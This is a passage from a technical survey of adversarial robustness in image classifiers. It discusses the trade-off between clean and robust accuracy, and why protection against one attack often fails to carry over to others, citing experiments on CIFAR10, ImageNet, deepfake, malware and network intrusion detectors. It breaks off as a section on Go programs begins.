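Most adversarially trained networks classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do, and the certified network's low clean accuracy is an extreme case of this. The gap for Mądry and colleagues' network on RobustBench is more than seven percentage points. Some researchers think accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Others attribute the gap to a shortage of data, current training methods or the usual definition of robustness.

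### A task in which the goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a list of numbers called features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is only weakly related to y, because it comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

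Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the first feature, which matches the label 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can reverse the average of the weak features by shifting them all towards the wrong label. The average then gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the first feature, because its value is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first feature therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

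Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of at most δ must satisfy

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · δ

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the clean error. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a clean error of 4% can reach at most 76%.

The limit comes from inputs whose first feature indicates one label while the weak features indicate the other. Without an attack, these conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack they make up 95%, and the first feature is right. The two groups look identical, so a classifier has to treat them the same way. If its clean error is 1%, it can follow the first feature in at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% of conflicts, which makes it right on at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of attacked inputs. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, all the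 features indicate the wrong label, and a classifier that answered against all of them would get most clean inputs wrong.

More data would not remove the conflict, because it is part of the task. Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real images behave similarly by training simple linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the most informative pixels also produced a fairly robust classifier. As the researchers added less informative pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

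### Choosing a point on the trade-off

TRADES, the training method mentioned earlier, makes the balance adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the boundary into another class. One CIFAR10 network had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%. Its robust error of 43.39% was therefore the sum of a 15.08% clean error and a 28.31% boundary error.

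The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max_(x′) L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output on the unaltered image, x′ is any permitted version of that image, and β is the weight on robustness (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). The second term does not depend on the correct label, so a very large β favors giving every image the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

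| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increases robust accuracy by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and increases robust accuracy by only 6. The tradeoff also depends on the task. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

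### Too little data

People can recognise slightly altered photographs, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust presumably exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) gave a possible reason why training for robustness might still lower ordinary accuracy. They showed that even correctly labelled extra examples can increase ordinary error when data are limited.

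Their simplest example has three weights. The true rule adds the first and third numbers of the input, so its weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many weights fit it, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1).

The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further from its own. On the input (0, 3, 1), where the right output is 1, the old weights give 1 and the new ones give 2.5. If the second number in the input varies much more than the first, the average error increases. For example, if the second has a mean square of 10 and the first has a mean square of 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would determine all three weights correctly and remove the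 problem.

On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR10. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Both patterns are possible, according to a proof by Min and colleagues that Raghunathan and colleagues cite. It shows that for weak attacks in a simplified setting, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks.

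Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels them, and a second network then trains adversarially on the newly labelled images and the original ones. They proved that, for linear regression without noise, the method improves robustness without increasing ordinary error. They also tested it on CIFAR10 with 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
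|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both ordinary and robust accuracy for PGD and TRADES. They also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between networks that both had them. Between those networks, the gap in ordinary accuracy between ordinary and PGD training was 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra images. A shortage of data explains much of the loss, but half a million more images did not remove it.

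### Are the classes far enough apart?

If photographs of cats and dogs were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other within the allowed pixel changes, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested whether this happens in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each test image, they found the closest training image from a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel.

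| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Every measured distance between samples of different classes is more than twice the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists in this case, provided the whole classes are as far apart as the samples. This classifier chooses the class nearest to the input. If two classes are at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r is still closest to its own class.

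They argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not carry over to real images. The weak features in that task can take any value, so the classes overlap, and the attacker can shift each feature by at least the distance between the classes' average values.

The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train it. To use it, an engineer would have to know every possible picture of a cat. The distances were also measured only between existing photographs. An attacked picture of a cat might look like a dog to people without being close to any dog picture in the dataset, and some of the invalid CIFAR10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found looked like a different object.

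Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss seen in practice mainly to poor generalisation, meaning that networks do much worse on new images than on training images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. An ordinary network scored 93.81% on the test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both rose, the original network can't have reached the best possible trade-off between them. On CIFAR10 the gains were smaller, and the robust network with dropout that did best on clean images still scored more than seven points below an ordinary network.

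### A definition that penalises correct answers

The usual definition of robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer throughout the permitted region, even if the right answer changes within it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, so an attacker with budget ε can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a robust error of 100%, while one that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50% and so counts as more robust.

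Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this flaw causes part of the trade-off. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y for image x, and q(y|x) the network's estimate. With D as a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE, are

usual = E [ max_(x′) D( p(y|x), q(y|x′) ) ]

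SCORE = E [ max_(x′) D( p(y|x′), q(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE differs from the usual definition only in comparing the network's answer at x′ with the truth at x′ instead of at x. Suppose a blurry picture is a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly altered version is a cat with probability 0.6. A network that gives exactly these probabilities has a SCORE of zero, but the usual definition counts its 0.6 as an error because it differs from 0.9.

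Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so SCORE can't be calculated directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if D is a true distance, SCORE lies between |R − C| and R + C, where R is the usual robust error and C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Reducing R therefore helps at first. But once R falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit on SCORE, because the network's predictions now vary less than the true probabilities do. In their one-dimensional example, SCORE began to rise at about this point. For real images, they replaced the usual measure of difference in the training loss with squared error, and their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench.

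This explanation partly conflicts with the one from class separation. If classes are so far apart that the right answer never changes within the budget, C is close to zero and the two definitions are nearly equivalent. The invalid images on CIFAR10 suggest that the right answer does change for a minority of images, so a better definition would probably recover only part of the lost accuracy.

### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

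Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial examples to make networks more accurate on ordinary photographs. But plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, as it usually does. On ImageNet, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

The AdvProp training method is based on the suspicion that the loss of ordinary accuracy comes from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the outputs of neurons using their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, so mixing them gives figures that suit neither. AdvProp gives each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. After training, the engineer discards the layers for adversarial images.

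AdvProp raised the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 gained at least 0.6 points, and smaller ones gained at most 0.4. EfficientNet-B7 also gained 7 points on difficult, unaltered photographs. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method with ResNet-50, a different design, and found a gain of 0.8 points on ImageNet.

Training on adversarial examples does not always lower clean accuracy, as AdvProp raises it. But AdvProp has a different goal from adversarial training, since the finished network uses the normalisation layers for clean images. Its higher clean accuracy is not evidence that it resists attack.

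### The measured cost

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked for that figure for all 186 robust networks in four sections of RobustBench and found a match for 184. Bunzel used an ordinary network of the same design where its clean accuracy was available, and one of a related design for the other 94.

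| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

The average loss of 17.47 points for CIFAR100 is doubtful. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR100 network is 20.21 points less accurate than its approximate match, which implies that the match was 95.34% accurate. Bunzel gives the same accuracy for the matching design on CIFAR10, a much easier dataset. If the comparison used the CIFAR10 figure by mistake, the average loss is too high, and the 13.96 points from ten exact matches is the safer estimate.

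Bunzel counts two robust networks that were more accurate on ordinary images than their baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR10 and 0.39 on ImageNet, although the paper also describes a third that was more accurate by 0.17. These results are weak evidence that a network can be made robust without losing ordinary accuracy. The 0.40-point gain is over a baseline that was only approximately matched, and the ImageNet baselines used an older training recipe, so part of the 0.39-point gain could come from better training in general. About a quarter of the robust networks in the first CIFAR10 section also used extra training data, which can hide some of the loss in accuracy.

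Whether robustness is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose every mistake is equally harmful, and attacks always succeed against the ordinary network. Based on the RobustBench figures, Mądry and colleagues' network then makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 record holder, the threshold is about 1.5%. Yang and colleagues note that most practical systems rarely receive adversarial inputs, so even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs can outweigh the protection.

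### A recent attempt to reconcile the goals

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the training attacks on images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. This hardly affected robust accuracy, and at a suitable attack strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

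The RAAT method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near a boundary. It also adds a second term to the loss. RAAT makes two varied copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. The term penalises the network if its output on this blend differs from its outputs on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This trains the network to change its output gradually as the image changes.

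Compared with PGD training, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a larger network, clean accuracy rose by 0.05 points and robust accuracy by 0.80. RAAT improves the trade-off but does not come close to removing it, since Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, more than nine points above the ResNet-18 trained with RAAT.

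### Why light retraining looks almost free

The small losses of clean accuracy in the RobOT experiments are consistent with the much larger losses from adversarial training. The retrained networks only had to correct a limited set of stored failures, which is far easier than withstanding every change within the budget. A network that does the latter may have to stop using features that help on ordinary images.

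In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to be more robust lost more clean accuracy. Their ordinary CIFAR10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. The robust accuracies below use the same norm and budget as training did.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 20/255 | 91.77% | 84.70% |
| L∞, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| L∞, 8/255, half of each batch | 84.72% | 37.56% |
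| L∞, 8/255, all of each batch | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Protection against the weakest attack lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, while protection against the strongest lowered it by more than 12. Leaving half of each batch unaltered recovered about five points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by about four.

The constructed task behaves the same way. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack. That is better than the first feature's 95%, so a classifier can keep using the weak features and lose no clean accuracy.

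The effect on ordinary accuracy depends on the kind of change made to the images as well as its size. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Accuracy under the worst tested rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

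## When protection against one attack does not extend to others

Training a network on rotated images can make it better at recognising them without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images, but it may not protect the network against other changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR10 network on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels. It classified about 83% of test images correctly under the worst rotation and shift, but none under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. A network trained against those pixel changes classified 71% correctly under them, but only 9% under rotations and shifts, where an ordinary network classified 6% correctly.

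Retraining a network on one attack can fail to protect it against another for two reasons. The new attack may make changes that the training attack could not, or the network may have learned to recognise something peculiar to the training attack.

### Boxes and balls

An attack with budget ε may use any image in a box around the original under the L∞ norm, or in a ball of radius ε under the L2 norm. A CIFAR10 image contains 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, common budgets are 8/255 for the box and 0.5 for the ball.

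At a corner of the box, every number has changed by 8/255, so the change has a length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the radius of the ball. But an attacker limited to the ball can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the box allows. Neither region therefore contains the other. A network that resists every change in the box is guaranteed to resist an L2 change only if that change is also in the box. The largest L2 ball that fits in the box has a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

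The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. With a budget of 12, an attacker can raise 12 of the image's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1 or change all of them by about 1/255 each. L1 attacks therefore suit an attacker who wants to change a few pixels drastically.

These differences affect which features a network can safely use. Suppose two linear classifiers label an input positive if its score is above zero. A positive input has one strong feature with a value of 1 and a hundred weak features with a value of 0.1 each. The first classifier uses only the strong feature, with a weight of 1. The second uses only the weak features, with a weight of 0.1 each. Both give the input a score of 1.

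An L∞ attacker changes every feature, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 attacker does best by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε times that weight.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack, budget 0.2 | L1 attack, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Weak features only | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
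| Equal mixture | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

No mixture of the two classifiers withstands both attacks, because the strong feature would have to make up more than 56% of the total to withstand the L∞ attack and less than 50% to withstand the L1 attack. But if each attack can make changes only half as large, the equal mixture withstands both, with scores of 0.45 and 0.5. So whether two kinds of robustness conflict can depend on how large the permitted changes are.

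Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues used to show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. For certain L∞ and L1 budgets, every possible classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Robustness to rotations and shifts conflicts with robustness to L∞ changes in nearly the same way, because the attacker can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such tasks are much simpler than real data.

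On real images the conflict is milder but still substantial. The CIFAR10 network that got 71% right under L∞ attacks got 16.4% right when the attacker could choose between an L∞ attack and an L1 attack for each image. This second figure, called the union accuracy, can never exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single attack, as *S2O* (2026) points out.

### One hundred and eighty attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 CIFAR10 networks under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides the three norms, the attacks included shifting colours, moving pixels slightly, warping the image and altering its JPEG compression. Since some attacks are much harder to resist than others, they scored each network relative to a specialist:

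score = 100 × (network's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack)

The specialist is a ResNet-18 trained against that particular attack. A network that is 40% accurate where the specialist is 50% accurate scores 80.

The best average score was 67.76, so protection did extend to many attacks outside training. But the highest score any network got on its own worst attack was 3.30. Since a specialist cannot be more than 100% accurate, each of the 16 networks classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, which is worse than the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would get right.

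Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No network scored above 38.48 against warping. This is understandable, since a slight shift of a sharp edge changes some pixels far more than the usual L∞ budget allows, even though the picture looks almost the same.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a smaller gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR10 networks. The measured gap depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes.

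### Learning to recognise the attack

Tramèr and Boneh examined an MNIST network trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and the network had learned first-layer neurons that stay at zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. This filters out most of an L∞ attacker's changes, but an L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold. The network correctly classified only 6.8% of test images against attacks in all three norms.

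The thresholds also caused gradient masking. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so only gradient-free attacks exposed the weakness. Training on all three norms did not solve this, because the network again learned thresholds. These made it look robust to gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks during training, but it was only 52% accurate under gradient-free ones.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (January 2026) gives a clearer case of learning the attack. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas trained five detector designs to tell real pictures of faces from fake ones. They then used adversarial augmentation, retraining each design from fresh weights on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. They computed the adversarial images against the original detectors using FGSM, PGD and FPBA, an attack on deepfake detectors that alters an image's frequency pattern as well as its pixels. All three attacks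 had the same L∞ budget of 9/255.

The table gives the share of attacked test images that fooled the detectors, averaged over the five designs.

| Attack used in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Each detector resisted its training attack almost completely but remained vulnerable to the others. Every attacked image lay inside the same box, so differences in budget cannot explain this. FGSM is the weaker attack, so a detector that had become robust to changes within the box would have resisted FGSM at least as well as it resisted PGD. The PGD-trained detectors had probably learned to recognise patterns that PGD leaves in an image. The lower accuracy of RobOT's retrained networks on other tools' images may have a similar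 cause.

Even the near-zero figures are weak evidence of protection against new attacks, because Serrano and colleagues computed the test images against the original detectors too. Changing the weights may by itself explain some of the partial protection against other attacks, since FGSM images computed on one ordinary detector fooled ordinary detectors of other designs only 56.5% of the time.

When the researchers trained a network on two of the attacks, the third still succeeded on 30% to 36% of images. Adding a second attack to training helped against PGD but made little difference against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD and FGSM together was slightly worse than training on PGD alone.

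### Malware detectors

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) tested two attacks that make very different changes. The detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18, and its operators update it every month as new malware appears. PGD slightly changes every pixel of this image. MalGuise rewrites the program itself, redirecting some function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect, so the malware still works. This changes a few small areas of the image.

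Before any adversarial fine-tuning, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time. Fine-tuning against PGD with a budget of 2/255 reduced PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and fine-tuning against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's to between 3% and 5%. These results are stronger than those for the deepfake detectors because the researchers attacked the fine-tuned detectors themselves.

The protection did not carry over in either direction. PGD still succeeded every time against the detectors fine-tuned on MalGuise. The detectors fine-tuned on PGD were not reliably better against MalGuise. At two of the three alarm thresholds, nearly all were about as vulnerable as the original or more so. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between attacks that make small changes everywhere and attacks that make larger changes in a few places.

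MalGuise rarely succeeded against the original detector, so PGD training had little room to help. PGD changes the image directly, and there may be no working program that matches the altered image. PGD's 100% success rate therefore shows how sensitive the detector is, but not that a criminal could exploit that sensitivity so easily.

### Network intrusion detectors

Training a model on many attacks at once can still protect it better against some than others. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (September 2026), Alatawi tested 15 models that classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious, using eight attacks to disguise malicious records as normal ones. Alatawi then retrained the models on examples from the attacks, with "adversarial" as a third label alongside "normal" and "attack".

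After retraining, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 56% to 25%, though Alatawi's summary gives the starting figure as 41%. FGSM then succeeded 3% of the time and PGD 5%, but ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model repeatedly, succeeded 44% of the time, and an L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack 39%. The Carlini–Wagner attack had succeeded only 9% of the time against ensembles of models without adversarial training.

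Alatawi also trained a classifier to identify which attack had altered each record, and it was right 97% of the time. Attacks evidently leave distinctive traces, and a retrained model can learn those traces instead of becoming robust in general. But it may not learn even a clear trace. The classifier identified ZOO almost perfectly, yet ZOO got past the retrained models more often than any other attack.

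The best defence combined many adversarially trained decision trees. It stopped seven of the eight attacks completely and reduced the success rate of the other, ZOO, to 27%. However, Alatawi computed every attack against a single neural network and used the same attacks for training and testing. The experiment therefore did not test the defence against an attack left out of training, or against one designed to defeat it.

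### Noise, fog and snow

The same limitation can appear without an attacker, when noise damages the images. In one experiment, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) trained networks on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. It then tested them on images with uniform noise, which changes pixels by random amounts within a fixed range. The networks did no better than chance, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

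Protection does carry over between some other combinations of attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with a CIFAR10 network already trained against L∞ attacks. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack, then on the next, and measured how each round changed its accuracy under the other attacks. Their 21 attacks included worst-case versions of fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression, as well as attacks under the three norms.

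Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most of the other image changes, but training on most of the other changes reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks. This may be because an attack limited only by a norm can alter pixels in almost any pattern, while simulated fog can alter them in only a few ways. A network can therefore learn to cope with fog without learning to cope with other patterns.

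Training on natural changes sometimes helps against adversarial ones, as it did for the person detectors described earlier. But how similar two kinds of damage look to people doesn't reliably predict whether training on one will help against the other, so engineers have to measure the effect for each pair.

### Training on several attacks

An obvious remedy is to include more attacks in adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways of doing this. If A_k(x) is the version of image x produced by attack k, and there are n attacks, the two training losses are

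worst = max_k L(θ, A_k(x), y)

average = (1/n) Σ_k L(θ, A_k(x), y)

The first method trains only on the most damaging version of each image, while the second trains on all of them. With L∞ and L1 attacks on CIFAR10, the first gave a union accuracy of 61.1% and the second 59.4%, compared with 16.4% from L∞ training alone. But separate networks trained for each attack reached 71.0% against L∞ and 66.2% against L1, so a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2% if defending against one attack didn't conflict with defending against the other.

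Protection against each attack separately may also fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh rotated images by a fraction of the permitted angle and changed pixels by the remaining fraction of the permitted amount. This lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR10 network trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of an MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Combining L∞ and L1 changes was less effective, lowering accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, the combination would not help the attacker. If one attack at full strength lowers the score by 1 and the other lowers it by 0.6, half of each lowers it by 0.8, so the first attack alone works better. Rotation is different because it moves features around, which can make the remaining pixel changes more effective.

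Training on every attack at once also takes more computation, roughly in proportion to the number of attacks. Training on the attacks one after another avoids this, but when Wang and colleagues tried it, the result was a net loss of accuracy over all the rounds of fine-tuning, because later rounds undid earlier gains.

They explain this with an approximate limit on how much a step in the weights can change the average loss over all the attacks:

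change in average loss ≲ −g · s · cos ψ + ½ · λ · s²

Here s is the length of the step and g is the slope of the average loss. The angle ψ lies between the direction that would lower the average loss fastest and the direction that helps against the current attack. The curvature λ measures how quickly the slope changes. If g is 1, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ is 10, a step of 0.05 gives a limit of −0.0125 on the change in average loss, so the average loss falls. With a step of 0.2 the limit is +0.1, and the average loss may rise. Training on a single attack for several epochs amounts to taking one long step, so it may also raise the average loss.

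Switching between attacks frequently keeps the weights from drifting far towards any one of them. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of switching over ten epochs of fine-tuning. Their own method, CAS, chooses one attack for each batch, favouring those that have recently improved robustness overall. The accuracies below are for CIFAR10, with the three norms counting for half and the other 18 attacks for the other half. The times are averages over three datasets.

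| Fine-tuning method | Average robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | – |
| One random attack per batch | 51.4% | 40 minutes |
| CAS | 51.8% | 40 minutes |
| All 21 attacks per batch, averaged | 51.5% | 13 hours |
| All 21, with conflicts between gradients reduced | 52.1% | 13 hours |

Fine-tuning on a mixture of attacks clearly worked, and choosing one at random worked nearly as well as the much slower methods. But these results are averages over attacks that the networks had trained on. When Wang and colleagues added attacks to the training in small groups, robustness to some groups rose clearly only after those groups were added. Robustness to norm-bounded attacks declined slightly as more attacks were added.

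### Adding attacks as they appear

Nobody can list every future attack, so some researchers update the network whenever a new attack appears. Talluri describes a 2025 method called continual robust training, which adds a penalty based on the network's output scores to help the network keep its protection against earlier attacks. The developers tested the method on more than 100 combinations of attacks.

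The method still learns only from a known list of attacks, and Talluri notes that it gives no guarantee against types outside that list. The network is also updated only some time after a new attack appears, and an opponent can then start looking for attacks on the updated network.

### Attacks computed on robust networks

Adversarial training can also help attackers. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights may compute adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested whether adversarially trained networks make better substitutes. They adversarially trained image classifiers of 36 designs and obtained ordinary versions of the same designs. For the main comparison, they computed attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs.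 The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked networks.

| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks computed on adversarially trained networks did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because adversarially trained networks rely more on features such as an animal's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on local texture. If so, different robust networks would share many features, and an attack that disrupts those features in one network would also work on another. Their evidence is a small number of pictures showing which pixels influenced a network's answer, so this explanation is less certain than the accuracy figures.

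The attacks in both rows had a budget of 16/255, so the comparison between them is fair. But the networks had trained with a budget of only 2/255, so the 13% does not show that adversarial training failed at the budget used in training. Anyone who tested a robust network only with attacks generated on ordinary networks would have measured an accuracy of 48% and missed the much more damaging attacks.

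### When protection carries over

Protection is more likely to extend to a new attack if training included stronger changes of the same kind. In the malware study, detectors fine-tuned with a PGD budget of 8/255 generally also resisted attacks at 2/255, but the reverse was not true. At one alarm threshold, attacks at 8/255 succeeded 70% of the time against detectors fine-tuned at 2/255, compared with 9% against similar detectors fine-tuned at 8/255.

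Protection can carry over from one kind of attack to another better than it does in reverse. Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained CIFAR10 network was 53.4% accurate under L∞ attacks, while their L∞-trained network was only about 19% accurate under L1 attacks. If an engineer can train against only one attack, it is worth testing which choice gives more protection against the others.

Protection also extends better to new images that resemble the training images. Serrano and colleagues trained their deepfake detectors on one collection of faces and tested them on another made with a different face-swapping method. Training on all three attacks reduced their average success rate from 85.7% to 1.1% on the original collection but raised it from 53.0% to 59.1% on the new one. The detectors separated unaltered genuine and fake images from the new collection slightly better than before, so they had not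 become worse in general.

Computing the training attacks on several networks can help against an attacker who uses a substitute network. Serrano and colleagues trained a detector on all three attacks. When they computed these only on a detector of the same design, attacks computed on other designs succeeded 20.1% of the time. Computing the training attacks on all five designs reduced this to 6.2%.

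More training data also improves average protection. Dai and colleagues added a million artificial images to adversarial training and obtained an average score of 69.14, higher than that of any of the 16 networks in their original comparison, but the worst-case score hardly changed. Smaller networks tended to resist a wider range of attacks than larger ones, which may have fitted the training attack too closely. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became more vulnerable to warping.

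## A test case: Go programs retrained against a known weakness

The game of Go provides an unusually complete record of what happens when engineers retrain a network against a known weakness and other people then train new attacks against the retrained network. An opponent in Go may try any legal sequence of moves, whereas in an image experiment the researcher decides which changes an attacker may make.

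Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### KataGo and its opponents

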